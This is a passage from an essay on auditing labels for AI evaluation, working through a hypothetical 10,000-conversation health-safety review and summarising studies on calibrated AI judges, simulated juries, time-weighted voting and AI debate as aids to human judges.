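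Labels that lay raters agree on need checking too. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an expert relabeled 120 German TikTok comments for hate speech without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority label on 88.3% of the comments. When the crowd was unanimous, the expert agreed 96.3% of the time, and so disagreed with about one unanimous label in 27.

Some makers of AI tests already check work that nobody has disputed. For *OMIBench* (2026), a set of science olympiad problems, senior reviewers rechecked a random 5% of new or changed examples each week, without knowing who had labelled them. The final audit of *EHR-Bench* (2026), a test for recruitment software, found 395 of 400 records correct. *VisJudge-Bench* (2025), on the quality of charts, gave experts a queue of all 3,090 tasks with the most disputed first. That order is sensible if the experts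 finish the queue, but if they stop halfway they will miss the least disputed charts, including any on which everybody made the same mistake.

### A worked example with 10,000 health conversations

Suppose a developer has 10,000 conversations about health and 1,000 of them contain advice that could harm someone, which is a plausible rate. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025), physicians assessed 888 answers, almost all collected in late 2024, and judged 5–13% unsafe, depending on the chatbot. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, about one in five of 15,555 real conversations were rated high-risk. That rate rose from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, so a developer can't assume that newer models need less checking, though people may ask them harder questions.

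Three lay raters read each conversation and clear or flag it. Each wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. Of the 1,000 harmful conversations, 700 contain something a careful lay reader could notice, and each rater flags 80% of these. The other 300 look fine without medical knowledge, perhaps because the chatbot left out a drug interaction, so each rater flags only 10% of them, the same rate as for harmless conversations. Overall, a lay rater catches 59% of the harmful conversations. If the raters work independently, they vote as follows.

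| Lay votes | Harmless | Harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three clear it | 6,561 | 224 | 6,785 |
| The raters disagree | 2,430 | 417 | 2,847 |
| All three flag it | 9 | 359 | 368 |

The developer accepts the unanimous flags and sends the 2,847 disagreements to experts, each of whom catches 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. At five minutes each, the disagreements would take one expert about 237 hours, or six working weeks. The experts find 375 of the 417 harmful conversations among them and wrongly flag 122 harmless ones.

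If the developer stops there, it has missed 266 harmful conversations, but it can't tell this from its own records. Knowing that experts miss one harmful conversation in ten, it would estimate that it had missed 42. The other 224 are among the conversations that all three lay raters cleared, which no expert has reviewed. Most were missed because the raters share a blind spot. If each rater still caught 59% of harmful conversations but their mistakes were unrelated, all three would have cleared only 69.

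To find out, the developer draws a random 1,000 of the 6,785 cleared conversations for expert review. About 33 are harmful. The expert flags 30 of these, but also 48 of the 967 harmless ones, because a 5% error rate produces many false alarms when harm is rare. If the developer treated all 78 flags as correct, it would estimate that about 530 of the cleared conversations are harmful, more than twice the true number.

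A second expert should therefore read the 78. That expert confirms about 29 of them, which implies roughly 200 harmful conversations among all those cleared, with a margin of error of about 70 either way. This estimate assumes that the two experts make unrelated mistakes. If they share a misconception, the second expert will confirm the first expert's mistakes.

The sample can also show where hidden harms are concentrated. Suppose 1,000 of the cleared conversations concern medicines, and these include 150 of the 224 hidden harms. The sample would then contain about 18 confirmed harms among 147 conversations about medicines, and 11 among the other 853. Given that difference, the developer could reasonably send all the remaining medicine conversations to experts. The table compares the options.

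| Plan | Expert readings | Harmful conversations missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay majority decides, no experts | 0 | 364 | 252 |
| Experts read the disagreements | 2,847 | 266 | 131 |
| Experts also read a random 1,000 cleared conversations, with a second reading of flags | 3,925 | 239 | 133 |
| Experts also read the remaining cleared conversations about medicines | 4,778 | 124 | 169 |
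| One expert reads each of the 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 450 |

The random sample catches few harms directly, but it is worth the effort because the developer learns from it that the problem exists and where to look. As a result, the combined plan misses only slightly more harm than having an expert read everything, while requiring less than half the work and producing far fewer false alarms.

The assumed experts are probably too accurate. Two such experts would agree on about 90% of conversations if their errors were independent. In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026), two medical trainees agreed on 78.3% of 60 conversations, although they had the harder task of identifying the first inappropriate answer. If experts instead caught 85% of harmful conversations and wrongly flagged 10% of harmless ones, reviewing only the disagreements would miss 287 harmful conversations and raise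 252 false alarms.

*The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) provides a precedent for sampling both agreed and disputed labels. It checked the two groups separately on health questions and combined the results to estimate that about 90–92% of the labels were acceptable overall. A developer that trains on its own labels would have to repeat these checks with new conversations each time, because training may favour the answers that lay raters wrongly approve.

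### Could an automated judge replace the lay raters?

The example has lay raters screen for medical harm, which they do badly. One could reasonably object that an AI model should do the screening instead, leaving lay people to judge thresholds and values. On narrow questions, a model may be good enough. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) confirmed the HealthBench finding that an AI grader with written criteria can agree with physicians as closely as they agree with one another. But the four AI judges in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* were more lenient than the clinicians, so a developer would need to check an automated screener's approvals too.

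Experts can also help build the AI judge. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisation Forum AI does this. Senior specialists assess AI answers in interviews and explain their reasoning. Staff turn the explanations into written standards, and other experts use these to label a set of answers. Engineers then adjust the judge until it reproduces the labels.

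Forum AI has tested the method on news. Two experts, applying the standards independently, agreed well on what kind of source an answer cited (Krippendorff's alpha 0.83) and fairly well on whether the answer was politically neutral (0.72). On the same two questions, the AI judge had F1 scores of 0.81 and 0.86 against the experts' agreed labels. F1 combines the share of true cases a judge finds with the share of its findings that are correct.

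For comparison, Goldfarb and colleagues asked two AI coding agents to write their own standards for judging sources without any expert labels. The calibrated judge agreed with experts on which sources were bad with a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.03 and 0.30 for the two agents. Part of this gap was inevitable because the agents had to guess how the experts defined a bad source. The calibrated judge's ratings of the sourcing of whole answers had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.14 and 0.16 for the agents.

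In the health example, such a judge could read all 6,785 cleared conversations. If it flagged half of the hidden harms and 5% of the harmless conversations, experts would have 440 more conversations to read and would find about 101 harms, compared with 27 in the random sample of 1,000. The developer would still need a random sample, because the judge and the lay raters may overlook the same harms.

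Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that another panel of equally qualified experts might set different standards. They have not yet validated their judge of factual accuracy, the quality that matters most for health. A new subject would need new experts and standards. They keep their test questions secret so that companies can't tailor models to them, but a company that used the judge as a training reward would be tailoring its model to the judge.

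### Simulated juries and running votes

Two other proposals are named after juries and deal mainly with disagreements over values. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) started from the fact that a majority vote implicitly decides whose opinions count. Their data contained 107,620 online comments, each rated for toxicity by five people from a pool of 17,280. They trained a model to predict how each person in the pool would rate a new comment.

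The person running the system then specifies a jury, for example six women and six men with a certain mix of races. The program draws many juries that fit the description, predicts each member's rating, and reports the median result along with how often other juries would have decided differently. Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries with 2.9 times as many non-white members as the juries implied by the original data. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications.

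The predicted votes are only estimates. On a scale from 0 to 4, the model missed an individual's rating by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a conventional model that predicts one rating for everybody.

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) warns against inferring a person's ratings from the groups they belong to. Gordon and colleagues partly avoid this by modelling individuals, though their model also uses group traits. Whether those traits help is still disputed. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) cites an experiment in which single traits, such as age, did not improve predictions, but reports that richer combinations of traits explain a substantial part of the differences between raters.

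A more basic objection is that whoever picks the jury can determine the result. Gordon and colleagues would reply that every system favours somebody's opinions and that theirs makes the choice visible. That is true, but it helps only if someone other than the developer can see the choice and contest it. A simulated juror also cannot raise a new concern or change its mind after hearing a good argument.

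Cho (2025), in *GrandJury*, proposes a system for collecting real votes over time. Each vote carries a date, a voter's code and the question the voter answered, which would give auditors the record they need. Recent votes count for more, according to the formula

new score = α × old score + (1 − α) × average of the new votes, where α = e^(−λ × time elapsed).

In Cho's example, λ is 0.1 per day. After three days the old score still has 74% of the weight, but after 30 days it has only 5%. This suits changing tastes, such as what people find funny. For safety questions it would be dangerous, because a toxicologist's warning would count for less as new users voted, even though the poison was still as toxic.

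The system also flags an answer for another look when its votes vary too much. One passage suggests flagging answers with a variance above 0.5, but the variance of votes between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.25. Another passage uses 0.05, which would work. The demonstration consists of 149 jokes by 31 AI models and reports no human votes, so nobody yet knows whether the method produces better decisions.

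### Can debate help lay judges?

A developer could help lay raters judge better instead of asking experts to correct them afterwards. One way is AI debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person decides which is right. This could help if false claims are harder to defend when an opponent can attack them.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether specific claims were true. They did so before and after either a debate or a conversation with a single AI adviser that argued for a randomly assigned side. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser went from 61.4% to 60.0%. The advantage of debate was 15.2 percentage points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 points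 for sceptics, which is small enough to be chance.

The single adviser was persuasive whether right or wrong. When it correctly contradicted mistaken participants, 75% changed to the right answer, but 51% of participants who were right gave up their answer when it contradicted them. An expert's note to a lay rater could have a similar effect.

Debate is not always the better choice, though, because these advisers were wrong half the time and real experts should be right much more often. If people reacted the same way to an adviser who was right nine times out of ten, Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that they would reach about 79% accuracy. Debate would be better only if the adviser was right less than about 70% of the time. It is therefore most promising where nobody can vouch for the adviser, for instance when an AI system argues for its own answer on a subject that few people understand.

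In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested participants on unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They chose participants so that about half began with a false general belief. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, an encouraging improvement, though random guessing would give 50%. A single adviser again made no clear difference.

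Groups did better when their members voted without talking. When Carro and colleagues combined people's separate votes after a debate and gave confident voters more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. When people instead discussed the debate in small groups, accuracy stayed at about 62–63%. This supports collecting private judgments, though short online chats may not bring out what a jury's deliberation can.

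Confidence after a debate also helped predict accuracy. Accuracy was 61.3% among all participants in these two conditions and 75% among the most confident, who made up about 28%. A developer could send the less confident judgments to experts first. But a quarter of the most confident people were still wrong, so experts would have to check a sample of their judgments as well.

AI judges benefited less from debate. When they were not told to hold a particular belief, only one of five commercial models judged significantly better after a debate. In panels of three copies of one model, a judge who alone held the correct view gave it up during discussion 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone was wrong adopted the correct view only 17.7% of the time. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. Minority members of an AI panel can therefore give way for the wrong reasons, as they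 can in a mixed tribunal.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps an AI judge. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Debate helped in three of five combinations of models, mainly because the judge approved fewer wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising errors, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no real advantage, and the judge tended to treat the criticism as testimony and summarise it without checking it.

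Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided most of the benefit. This suggests a shorter procedure than a full debate for lay raters, who would give a first answer, read one short critique with a source they could check, and then vote again in private. Elasky and colleagues tested only AI judges on problems with checkable answers, so it is still unknown whether a critique would help a lay person spot a missing drug interaction.
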